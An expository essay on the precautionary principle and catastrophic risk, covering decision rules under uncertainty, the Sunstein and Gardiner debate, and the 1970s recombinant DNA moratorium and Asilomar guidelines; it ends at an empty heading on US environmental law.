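# Precaution against possible catastrophe in climate, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and advanced AI

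## What precaution means and when a possible catastrophe justifies it

Precaution means acting against a possible harm before the evidence settles whether the harm is real. Most precautions concern ordinary hazards such as air pollutants, pesticides and medicines. The question of precaution has also come up over technologies that some people thought might cause a catastrophe, including engineered microbes, self-replicating machines, particle colliders and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). The precautionary principle is a family of rules on when a regulator may take precautions (the weak form) or must take them (the strong form).

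In the hard case, a developer wants to release a technology that may turn out to be useful and harmless, or ruinous, and nobody can say how likely either outcome is. The regulator still has to choose, since waiting has consequences too. She may restrict something harmless, which is a false alarm, or permit something harmful, which is a missed danger. Most disputes about precaution are about how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger, and who has the burden of proof.

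### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, which everyday speech often treats as the same thing. A regulator faces risk when she knows the probabilities, as a roulette player does. She faces uncertainty when she can list the outcomes but has no basis for assigning them probabilities. John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper twenty years ahead as an example. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) adds a middle case, bounded uncertainty, in which she knows that the chance of catastrophe is between, say, 1% and 10%, but nothing more. Ignorance goes beyond uncertainty, because she cannot even list the harms.

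Some economists reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as having assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies with the example of an urn that holds 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportion. Someone can bet on blue, but the bet gives no information about what the urn contains. The philosopher Jon Elster similarly argued that a political scientist could supply a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would consider acting on it. Sunstein and Elster seem right about regulation, where it matters whether any evidence supports the probability. But Sunstein also concedes that pure uncertainty is rare and that regulators can usually defend at least a range of probabilities.

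### From the Vorsorgeprinzip to the Commission's rules

The precautionary principle, in German *Vorsorgeprinzip* (roughly "principle of foresight"), grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, when lawmakers restricted substances they suspected of damaging forests and seas before the science was conclusive. In its 1982 World Charter for Nature, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a demanding version, under which an activity should not proceed unless people fully understand its potential adverse effects. Ten years later, governments at the Rio Earth Summit adopted a milder one. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against "threats of serious or irreversible damage".

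In January 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and produced a statement that went further still. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

The Rio text is the standard weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, regulators cannot use a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for inaction, but they can still weigh costs. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, thinks no reasonable person could object to this version, but he still thinks it has a use. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming until its seriousness was certain.

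Sunstein defines the strong version as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible threat to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, presented a rule of this kind to a US Senate subcommittee, under which an activity that might cause damage could not go ahead until scientific evidence showed that the damage would not occur. The law professor Richard Stewart distinguishes four kinds of precautionary rule. The first only keeps uncertainty from blocking regulation, the second adds a margin of safety, the third requires the best available technology, and the fourth prohibits the activity. The last two do not apply if the activity's proponents show that it poses no appreciable risk.

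The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is an attempt to turn the idea into administrative procedure. Before invoking the principle, officials must identify a potentially dangerous effect, evaluate the available science as completely as they can, and find that the data leave the risk too uncertain to determine. Any measure they then adopt has to meet several conditions:

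- It must be proportional to the chosen level of protection. Officials should not aim at zero risk, although a total ban may sometimes be the only adequate response.
- It must not discriminate between comparable situations.
- It must be consistent with measures in similar areas where the data are complete.
- Officials must examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting.
- They must review the measure as evidence arrives. It has no fixed expiry date and lasts while the data remain inconclusive and the risk remains too high for society to accept.

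The measure may also make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. Funding research or warning the public counts as precaution too. Officials should take a minority scientific view into account if its holders are credible. The Commission is more cautious than the Wingspread group about shifting the burden of proof. According to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers must ordinarily demonstrate a danger, except with medicines, pesticides and food additives. Officials may shift the burden to a producer case by case, but not as a general rule.

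This is mostly the weak version with procedural duties added. It specifies what officials should examine and explicitly leaves the acceptable level of risk to politics. It gives much less guidance on how to weigh a harm whose probability nobody knows.

### Expected value and maximin

Suppose that, compared with the world as it stands, a new technology would bring benefits worth 100 if it is safe and do damage worth 10,000 if it is dangerous. Restricting it would prevent both the benefits and the damage, leaving the value at zero.

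| | Technology is safe | Technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Permit** | +100 | −10,000 (missed danger) |
| **Restrict** | 0 (false alarm, 100 forgone) | 0 |

Expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results. If *p* is the probability that the technology is dangerous, permitting it is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) − 10,000 × *p*, and restricting it is worth zero. Expected value therefore favors restricting only when *p* exceeds 100 / 10,100, or about 0.99%. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, does not use *p*. The worst outcome is −10,000 for permitting and 0 for restricting, so a regulator who follows maximin always restricts.

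| Probability of danger | Expected value of permitting | Choice by expected value | Choice by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | +99.99 | Permit | Restrict |
| 0.1% | +89.9 | Permit | Restrict |
| 0.5% | +49.5 | Permit | Restrict |
| 1% | −1 | Restrict, barely | Restrict |
| 5% | −405 | Restrict | Restrict |

Maximin and expected value give different answers when the probability of catastrophe is below 0.99%. At one in a million, a regulator who follows maximin gives up benefits worth almost 100 to remove an expected loss of 0.01, which looks hard to defend. Under expected value, she should still restrict the technology unless she is about 99% sure that it is safe, because the loss from a missed danger is a hundred times the loss from a false alarm. If the possible damage were only 100, she could allow the technology once she thought it more likely safe than not. The proper standard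 of proof therefore depends on the stakes. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues more generally in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that a judgement about what counts as enough evidence of safety is partly a judgement about how bad unnecessary regulation is compared with harm.

A range of probabilities may be enough for her to decide. Every figure between 2% and 10% favours restriction, and every figure between 0.01% and 0.5% favours permission, so she could act on either range if she can defend it. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis and gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It should go ahead because even the lowest estimate of its benefits exceeds its cost.

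The decision is harder when the range includes the threshold, say from 0.1% to 5%. One old suggestion is to treat each possibility as equally likely. If the possibilities are danger and no danger, this gives a 50% chance of danger, which clearly justifies restriction. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the example supports him, because a regulator who listed 200 harmless scenarios and one dangerous one would get a probability of about 0.5% by the same method and would permit the activity.

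Very large losses also bring the two rules closer together. If the damage is 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, the threshold drops to about 0.01%, and for human extinction it might be lower than any probability a regulator could measure. Economists have formalized this worry using heavy-tailed distributions of climate damages, in which extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the expected loss. An estimate of one in a million may also be wrong because of an error in the reasoning behind it.

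### Sunstein's objection

The row of zeros for "Restrict" is the least realistic part of the example, because restrictions also cause harm or leave in place harm that the technology would have removed. Both kinds of harm are countervailing risks. Sunstein's 2003 article objects to the strong version of precaution on these grounds. He argues that it leads to no policy, rather than a bad one, because it forbids every option that carries a possible risk to health or the environment, and all options do, including inaction.

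Arsenic in American drinking water is one of his cases. The Clinton administration wanted to cut the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change would cost more than $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save ran from about five a year to more than a hundred. On a strong reading of precaution, those possible deaths require the stricter limit. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency reported that high treatment costs had already forced some water companies to close, leaving people to dig wells with even worse water. Since those wells could also kill people, the same reading forbids the stricter limit. Extensive testing of medicines creates the same conflict, because it protects patients from bad drugs but withholds good ones from other patients. So does a ban on nuclear power that leads a country to burn more coal.

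Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people find direction in the strong version of the principle, even if it gives none. People feel losses more keenly than gains they never received, assume that nature is benign, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect probabilities and overlook the wider effects of regulation. Because they miss some of the risks, the principle seems to support only one course of action.

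Maximin gives an answer but does not avoid the problem, because the answer depends on which catastrophes the analyst includes. Suppose the technology would prevent a pandemic that would otherwise cause a loss of 12,000, whether or not the technology proved dangerous in other ways. The worst outcome of restricting it is then −12,000, against −10,000 for permitting it, so someone following maximin would now permit it.

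### Replies to the objection

Some defenders think Sunstein has attacked a position few people hold. The legal scholar Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, reads the strong version as a rule about the burden of proof. It requires firms to research the hazards of their products before harm occurs, but it doesn't demand the elimination of all risk or ignore trade-offs. This reading avoids paralysis, but a regulator still has to decide how much proof of safety is enough, and to do that she has to consider the stakes in the table again.

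Another reply is to screen out fanciful threats. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports that scholars of the principle seem to agree that precaution needs a realistic possibility of harm. This screen is necessary, but Steel shows why it is not sufficient. If the precaution's side effects are also realistic possibilities, as the contaminated wells were, the principle again recommends both for and against the precaution.

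The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) accepts maximin only in cases that meet three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls's theory of justice: the decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, they care little for what they could gain by gambling, and the gamble could end in an outcome they cannot accept. In a 2006 essay, which Sunstein quotes at length, Gardiner gives an example with two options. Option A ends either in $100 or in being shot, and option B in $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, B is the sensible choice, and it would be strange to call it timid.

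Gardiner argues that climate change meets the conditions, partly because estimates put the cost of stabilising emissions at about 2% of world production. Sunstein's 2024 essay disputes the point about cost. He expects much higher energy prices, leading to unemployment and poverty, and denies that governments can care "very little" about these effects. The disagreement is therefore about the second condition, and it is at least as much empirical as philosophical. A case can also appear to meet the conditions and then stop doing so as evidence comes in. Sunstein says that two other examples from this literature, Gardiner's genetically modified crops and Elster's nuclear power, now "look badly out of date".

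Steel raises a different objection, that Gardiner's core cases offer no guidance on what to do when their conditions loosen, because nearly every sensible rule gives the same answer when avoiding catastrophe requires almost no sacrifice. Sunstein's figures can illustrate the problem. One option yields 10 at best and −5 at worst, and another yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin favours the first. But if both options do well in the same circumstances and badly in the same circumstances, a regulator who minimises her greatest possible regret, the shortfall from the best she could have done, picks the second, because her greatest regret would be 1 instead of 5. Both rules have been proposed as readings of the precautionary principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that a single core exists, arguing that the varied precautions people take in navigation match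 ordinary intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Ambiguity aversion means deciding pessimistically because precise probabilities are missing, while risk avoidance means giving extra weight to bad outcomes whether or not probabilities are known. Gardiner's argument relies on ambiguity aversion, so it should weaken as reliable probabilities become available. Someone motivated by risk avoidance would not have that reason to give the worst case less weight.

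Steel's own account has three parts. Uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats; this works as a constraint on decision rules and does not select a policy. Each application then specifies a level of evidence, a type of harm and a precaution. "If irreversible harm is possible, ban the activity" is one version, and "if there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, substitute an alternative where feasible" is another. The last part, proportionality, is the one that answers Sunstein. Steel breaks it into consistency, under which the version that justifies a precaution must not also condemn it, and efficiency, under which the regulator picks the cheapest of the consistent precautions. (The Commission uses "consistency" for something else, likeness to existing measures.)

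The test applies to arsenic roughly as follows. If the bare possibility of deaths is enough to justify the stricter limit, the bare possibility of deaths from private wells is enough to rule it out, so that version of the principle fails. The evidence for the limit might meet a more demanding standard that the evidence about wells does not. If both meet it, the regulator should look for another precaution, perhaps the stricter limit together with money for small water companies. This partly answers the charge of incoherence, because it makes the side effects of a precaution part of the test. But where restriction and permission both threaten catastrophe on equally good evidence, no version may pass, and Steel accepts that the principle then cannot justify the action.

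In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) goes beyond criticism and defends precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to grasp the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later, and regulators may face uncertainty instead of risk.

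Sunstein has remained wary of maximin as a general rule. In *Maximin* (2019), he calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in most circumstances but lists four in which it is attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour eliminating the worst case, either because it is fairly probable or because it is bad enough to outweigh a tiny probability. The other two are fat-tailed distributions and Knightian uncertainty. He argues for restraint partly because a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend its whole budget on the first and have nothing left for a very bad hazard with a 90% chance of occurring. He also notes that a technology with a small or unknown chance of catastrophe may also have a small or unknown chance of enormous benefit, and he names artificial intelligence among the cases where eliminating the worst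 outcome would mean losing great gains.

Sunstein's 2024 position rests on two questions that regulators can often answer without probabilities: how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would give up by avoiding it. Where catastrophe is a real possibility and waiting would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if they result in some excess precaution. This puts him closer to Gardiner than their dispute suggests, though Gardiner requires the sacrifice to be small, whereas Sunstein will accept a larger one if the worst case is bad enough.

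### The Collingridge dilemma

The discussion so far covers a decision the regulator makes once, with the evidence she has. In practice she can often wait for more, and the Commission's duty of review assumes that more will come. David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in England, described the problem with waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody can foresee its effects until it is extensively developed and widely used. By then firms and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

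The earlier example can put rough numbers on this. At a 0.5% chance of danger, permitting the technology at once is worth 49.5. Suppose that a temporary halt would reduce the eventual benefit from 100 to 95, and that researchers would use the time to run a test that never mistakes a safe technology for a dangerous one. If the test catches every danger, the halt is worth about 94.5, far more than permitting or restricting outright. If it catches half of them, the halt is worth about 69.5. If it catches none, the halt is worth about 44.5, less than permitting at once, because the regulator has delayed the benefit and learned nothing. Collingridge argues that this last case may be common, since much of the evidence comes only with use.

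His own remedy was to favour technologies that people can introduce in small steps and alter later, so that mistakes do little damage and people learn from them quickly. This seems sound for most technologies, but it works badly for a harm that spreads by itself or that nobody can reverse. The first serious mistake may then leave no chance to try again, so the regulator needs some way to learn about the danger without causing the harm.

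## Recombinant DNA in the laboratory, 1974 to the 1980s

In the mid-1970s, molecular biologists had just learned to combine genes from unrelated species, and they needed a way to study a danger without causing it. They chose containment, the use of physical or biological barriers to keep an organism from surviving or spreading outside a laboratory. They voluntarily stopped some experiments while they worked out the rules, and people still cite the episode as a model of responsible science.

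### What biologists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from two sources, often two species. Bernard Talbot describes the usual procedure in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids alongside their main chromosome. An enzyme cuts the plasmids open and cuts up the DNA of another organism, such as a frog. When scientists mix the two, some plasmids close with a piece of frog DNA inside. The scientists put these plasmids back into bacteria, and every time a bacterium divides, both daughter cells get a copy. The foreign DNA usually amounts to one gene or less in a cell with thousands.

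In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing one of the first experiments of this kind. He planned to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and then put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the second step.

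Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, recounts this history in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). The worry about SV40 had some basis, because several million people had received early polio vaccine contaminated with the virus. But when about 100 scientists reviewed the evidence on tumour viruses in January 1973, the data on those people showed no change in cancer rates.

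Later that year Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen combined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put the result into *E. coli*. Boyer described the method at a conference in June, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy asked Berg to do so.

### The Berg letter and the moratorium

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, known as the Berg letter, in *Science*. They pointed out that *E. coli* swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so new DNA might spread widely among people, animals and plants. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One would create plasmids that could make bacteria newly resistant to antibiotics or newly able to make toxins. The other would link DNA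 from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. For experiments with animal DNA in general, they asked only that colleagues think carefully first. They also called for an NIH advisory committee and an international meeting.

The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They had almost no data on how likely the harms were, so they faced uncertainty in Knight's sense. But their precaution was mild. The moratorium was temporary and covered a small part of the field. Under the letter's terms, it would last until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate methods for keeping the new molecules from spreading.

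### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Working groups had drafted rules but disagreed about how much protection was enough. The group on plasmids wanted detailed restrictions on many classes of experiment. The group on animal viruses thought that existing rules for tumour viruses were mostly sufficient. One member, the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis, dissented and wanted no such experiments until someone had developed safer vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry the foreign DNA into a cell). James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without the restrictions the plasmid group wanted.

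Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, argued that besides locking dangerous organisms in, scientists could build bacteria and vectors that would die if they got out. This idea made agreement easier. The organising committee wrote a statement overnight and put it to the meeting on the last morning. By Fredrickson's account, an overwhelming majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the statement as a whole. Cohen protested that he had not seen the final wording.

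The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), rests on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. Berg and his colleagues conceded that these estimates would be intuitive at first, so they wanted standards to start strict and loosen if the evidence allowed. They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. Random pieces of DNA from mammals and birds needed moderate-risk facilities and weakened bacteria, because such DNA might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. Most DNA from frogs, fish and simpler organisms needed only low-risk facilities. The group wanted to defer a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

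So the moratorium ended mainly because the second of the letter's two conditions had been met. Biologists knew little more about the hazard than they had seven months earlier, and Fredrickson says the forbidden experiments were the ones that would eventually have to supply the answers. This is almost exactly the difficulty Collingridge described. The pause did produce a way to reduce the harm from a mistake, which was worth having even without a better estimate of the probability.

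### The NIH guidelines of 1976

The new NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. It then spent over a year writing detailed guidelines, which the agency released in June 1976 and published in July. In its announcement, the National Institutes of Health (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

Maxine Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers, explains the system in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). Every permitted experiment with *E. coli* had a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3.

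| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| **P1** | Standard practice in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| **P2** | Safety cabinets for some operations, such as those likely to produce airborne droplets |
| **P3** | Air flows inward through the whole laboratory, so that it does not carry organisms out |
| **P4** | An isolated laboratory where people work through glove ports in airtight cabinets |
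| **EK1** | *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human gut, with approved vectors |
| **EK2** | A weakened K-12 system in which no more than about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
| **EK3** | An EK2 system whose weakness tests in animals have confirmed |

K-12 already had some of the properties the committee wanted, but it survives passage through the gut and might transfer its plasmid to another bacterium there. The guidelines therefore required plasmids that cannot transfer themselves. Such a plasmid could spread only if a second plasmid that can move between cells entered the bacterium and carried the first into a new host. For EK2, scientists also altered the bacteria. They could make a strain dependent on nutrients mostly absent outside the laboratory, or sensitive to sunlight and to the bile acids of the gut.

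Under the EK2 standard, if a technician accidentally swallowed 1,000 bacteria, the chance that even one survived would be about 1 in 100,000. But ten litres of dense culture, at a billion bacteria per millilitre, contains 10 trillion bacteria, and about 100,000 of them might survive if the whole culture escaped. This is one reason the guidelines always combined biological with physical barriers and paid attention to volume. The two kinds of barrier also tend to fail for different reasons, since a careless technician can make a safety cabinet ineffective without making the bacteria any hardier.

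Anyone who wanted to use a weakened strain bore the burden of proof and had to submit survival data for the NIH to approve. By January 1977 the agency had granted EK2 certification to a strain called χ1776 with two plasmids, and to one viral vector. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system.

The guidelines also banned some experiments for the time being:

- using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, such as the Lassa and yellow fever viruses, or from certain tumour viruses
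- deliberately cloning genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species
- giving microbes a drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, if this could make a medicine less useful
- growing more than ten litres of bacteria with recombinant DNA known to make harmful products, unless the committee granted an exception
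- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment, a ban whose later loosening led to lawsuits.

Singer's explanation of the bans is close to maximin. She grants that a P4 laboratory and strong biological containment might essentially keep these organisms from escaping, but argues that the possible damage if they did escape was too great. For everything else, the NIH accepted some chance of escape and tried to make it small. It acknowledged that its estimates had little support. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) states that confidence in the rules rested essentially on scientists' judgement, and that any chance of severe injury, "however low the probability", had to count as an environmental impact.

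The guidelines were legally a condition of funding. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), they at first bound only research that the NIH supported, and other federal agencies later imposed them on the scientists they funded. Private companies were free to ignore them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, several of them meant to cover private companies, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

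Some towns and states acted on their own. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about the subject beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions, and the council agreed.

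### Testing the fear

For the fear to come true, the bacteria had to escape and survive long enough either to cause harm themselves or to pass the foreign DNA on to something that could. Researchers could test some of these steps without releasing any bacteria.

The British bacteriologists Ephraim Anderson and William Smith had already presented experiments at Asilomar indicating that K-12 was unlikely to transfer plasmids to other gut bacteria. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 to review what was known about the strain concluded that it is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Berg had also changed his assessment of the risk by that autumn.

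The original worry about SV40 was that a harmless bacterium might still deliver a harmful virus. Israel, Chan and colleagues, including Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, examined this possibility in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979), using polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can give them tumours. They first tested the viral DNA without its protein shell. When injected into mice, the bare DNA was infectious at doses of a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of a microgram, but it was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times the infectious dose by injection, did not become infected.

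In companion experiments the group put the complete polyoma genome into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Bacteria with a single copy of the genome in a plasmid infected none of the mice, whether eaten or injected. Injecting bacterial viruses that carried two copies of the genome joined end to end did cause some infections, but these viruses were far less infectious than polyoma itself. Putting a tumour virus into *E. coli* therefore seems to make it much less dangerous, the opposite of what many had feared in 1974.

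This is good evidence about the route that worried Berg's critics most, but the experiments covered only one virus, one strain of bacterium and a few kinds of vector. They could not show what would happen with a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, where the bacterium itself does the damage and no virus has to escape. Even if none of 100 animals becomes infected, the true infection rate could still be about 3%. High doses partly compensate for this uncertainty, because a real accident would expose people to much less.

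### Relaxing the rules

The NIH issued the first major revision of its 1976 rules in December 1978, after sending a draft to more than 2,500 people and holding a public hearing. The revision lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous classes. The Falmouth consensus and several years of uneventful research probably influenced it more than the polyoma results, which were not published until early 1979. Officials may well have known of those results sooner, since Rowe worked at the NIH and had served on the committee that drafted the 1976 rules.

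The agency also changed who made the decisions. The advisory committee had begun with 14 members, all scientists, and now had 25, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, the environment, public health or similar subjects. Each university's safety committee needed at least two members from outside the institution. Anyone could propose a change to the guidelines, and the advisory committee had to discuss it in an open meeting after a period for public comment. The NIH then revised the rules about every three months, nearly always to relax them. In 1983, Talbot wrote that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without a demonstrated hazard.

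The years after 1978 are better evidence of safety than the years before. While strict containment was in force, an absence of accidents might have meant either that the organisms were harmless or that the barriers worked. After scientists did the same experiments with fewer barriers and still had no accidents, it became much more likely that the organisms were harmless.

In *Regulating Science* (1987), the legal scholar Valerie Fogleman reports that relaxing the rules tended to make the public more suspicious, because scientists who had once warned of danger were now making lucrative deals with industry. A regulator who starts strict and plans to loosen the rules later should probably expect this reaction, even when the evidence supports the change.

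### Was Asilomar a success?

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the usual favourable account, in which the moratorium slowed research briefly, and common rules then let it proceed safely and reassured the public. The claim about reassurance is too generous, because even Fredrickson, who defends the conference, describes half a decade of recrimination afterwards, with town meetings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court.

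Judged by what biologists know now, the specific fear about K-12 was a false alarm. The precaution delayed two types of experiment by seven months and kept many more under strict and often expensive containment for nearly four years. In 2007 Berg said that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks but that caution was sensible without data. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, from AI Impacts, also quotes him in 2015 recalling that the committee members privately thought there was probably little or no risk, though none of them could say it was zero. Fredrickson insists that anyone judging Asilomar should ignore both the absence of disasters and the later benefits, since nobody in the room could have known about either. That is the right way to test whether the decision was reasonable, and the decision passes fairly easily because the possible harm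 was large and the delay was short.

It does not address the criticism that the participants could have known more at the time. Anderson, who had worked on epidemics of intestinal infection, asked members of the plasmid group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. He later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Fogleman goes further, arguing that there was no scientific basis for expecting a hazard and that the risks proved overstated once specialists in infectious disease joined the discussion. She seems too harsh about the letter, whose signers said openly that they lacked data, but right about the specialists. The considerations that settled the matter at Falmouth in 1977 were partly available in 1975, and Fredrickson concedes that that year's conference moved too fast to absorb them.

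Other critics object that the conference was undemocratic. Berg chose the invitation list himself, and the 16 journalists present had to hold their stories until the end. An open letter from members of Science for the People, an organisation of activist scientists, asked for public participation and a longer moratorium, but the conference never formally discussed it. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later criticised the selection of participants, the limits on the agenda and the handling of dissent. Hurlbut, cited in *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), argues that a technology should be shaped by a shared idea of the public good, and not only by the people who stand to profit from it.

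The most serious of these complaints is that the agenda was narrow. The summary statement covers accidents but not someone making a dangerous organism on purpose. Yet according to Fogleman, intentional misuse was among the scientists' early concerns, and the NIH gave it a heading in the 1976 environmental statement. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* called the eventual uses of the technology "probably the gravest threat". Containment offers little protection against a person who wants an organism to spread, and this gap became more important once researchers began to alter dangerous pathogens deliberately.

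Berg replied that the conference succeeded because it stuck to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. He has a point, since 150 people barely agreed on laboratory rules in three and a half days and would hardly have settled biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes as well. But this only justifies leaving those subjects out of that meeting, and nobody convened another of comparable authority to discuss them. Krimsky's proposals would also have partly addressed Anderson's complaint, since he wanted nominations from infectious-disease organisations as well as environmental and workplace-safety groups. He admitted that opening the process risked losing control of the issues.

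Many of the original organisers met again in 2000, joined by philosophers, lawyers and officials. Blue and Hogan report that the participants no longer thought the original model appropriate. Opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. For the fiftieth anniversary, in February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar. The agenda covered artificial intelligence and also biological weapons, which the 1975 meeting had left out. Participants drafted a series of appeals, which they called entreaties, rather than a single consensus statement like the one of 1975, and individuals could choose which to sign.

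### Why the moratorium held

The National Library of Medicine describes the 1974 moratorium as universally observed, although it had no legal force and many scientists protested it. One explanation is that few people were able to break it. The method was new, scientists in the leading laboratories knew one another, and the letter's signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who had done the central experiments. Cohen had not been part of Berg's original group. He threatened to write his own letter because he was concerned that the restrictions would single out his field, and Berg then invited him to endorse the committee's report.

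Researchers also had a financial reason to comply, because the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States and could withdraw its support. In France, the government's research agency imposed a similar moratorium through its review of grants. Academic scientists had little to gain from cheating. Their reward was credit for a discovery, which they could get only by publishing the experiment and so revealing that they had done it.

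Scientists also had reason to fear outside regulation, which Berg told the Asilomar participants would follow if they did not regulate themselves. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described negligence suits and said the secretary of labor might gain authority over the scientists' laboratories. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement the next day.

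The moratorium required biologists to give up only two types of experiment for seven months. They could carry on with nearly everything else, and they knew that a meeting to reconsider the matter was already planned. Even so, the agreement was under strain by the end, with Watson calling for it to stop, and it might not have lasted for several years.

Commercial pressure was weak in 1974 because nobody had yet made a product. By the early 1980s, companies wanted to produce human insulin, growth hormone and interferon in bacteria, in volumes above the ten-litre limit. Several voluntarily submitted their plans to the NIH, and 51 companies had registered safety committees with the agency by 1983. But the rules were already getting looser and the NIH usually gave permission, so whether the companies would have accepted a halt was never tested.

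## Release of engineered bacteria and the worst-case rule in United States courts

The 1976 NIH guidelines banned the release of organisms with recombinant DNA into the environment, and the 1978 revision let the NIH director make exceptions. Containment was not an option for organisms meant for outdoor use, because they had to survive in the environment to work. An agency therefore had to decide how much it needed to know about a release before approving it. Opponents took that question to court under a general environmental law.

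### What the National Environmental Policy Act requires

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect on 1 January 1970, covers major actions by federal agencies that significantly affect the environment. These can include issuing permits and awarding grants as well as building dams. Before taking such an action, the agency must publish an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of the likely effects, the unavoidable harms and the alternatives. If the agency doubts that the effects will be significant, it can first write a shorter environmental assessment. It then either prepares the full statement or publishes a finding of no significant impact, with reasons.

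NEPA governs only procedure, so an agency may still go ahead with a harmful project once it has properly described the harm. But opponents can sue on the ground that the study was inadequate, and a judge who agrees can stop the project until the agency corrects it. They have used the Act in this way against dams, pesticides and, later, a particle collider. The agency must produce the information, but it does not have to prove that the project is safe. The Act does not cover private activity that needs no federal money or approval.

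### The frost experiment

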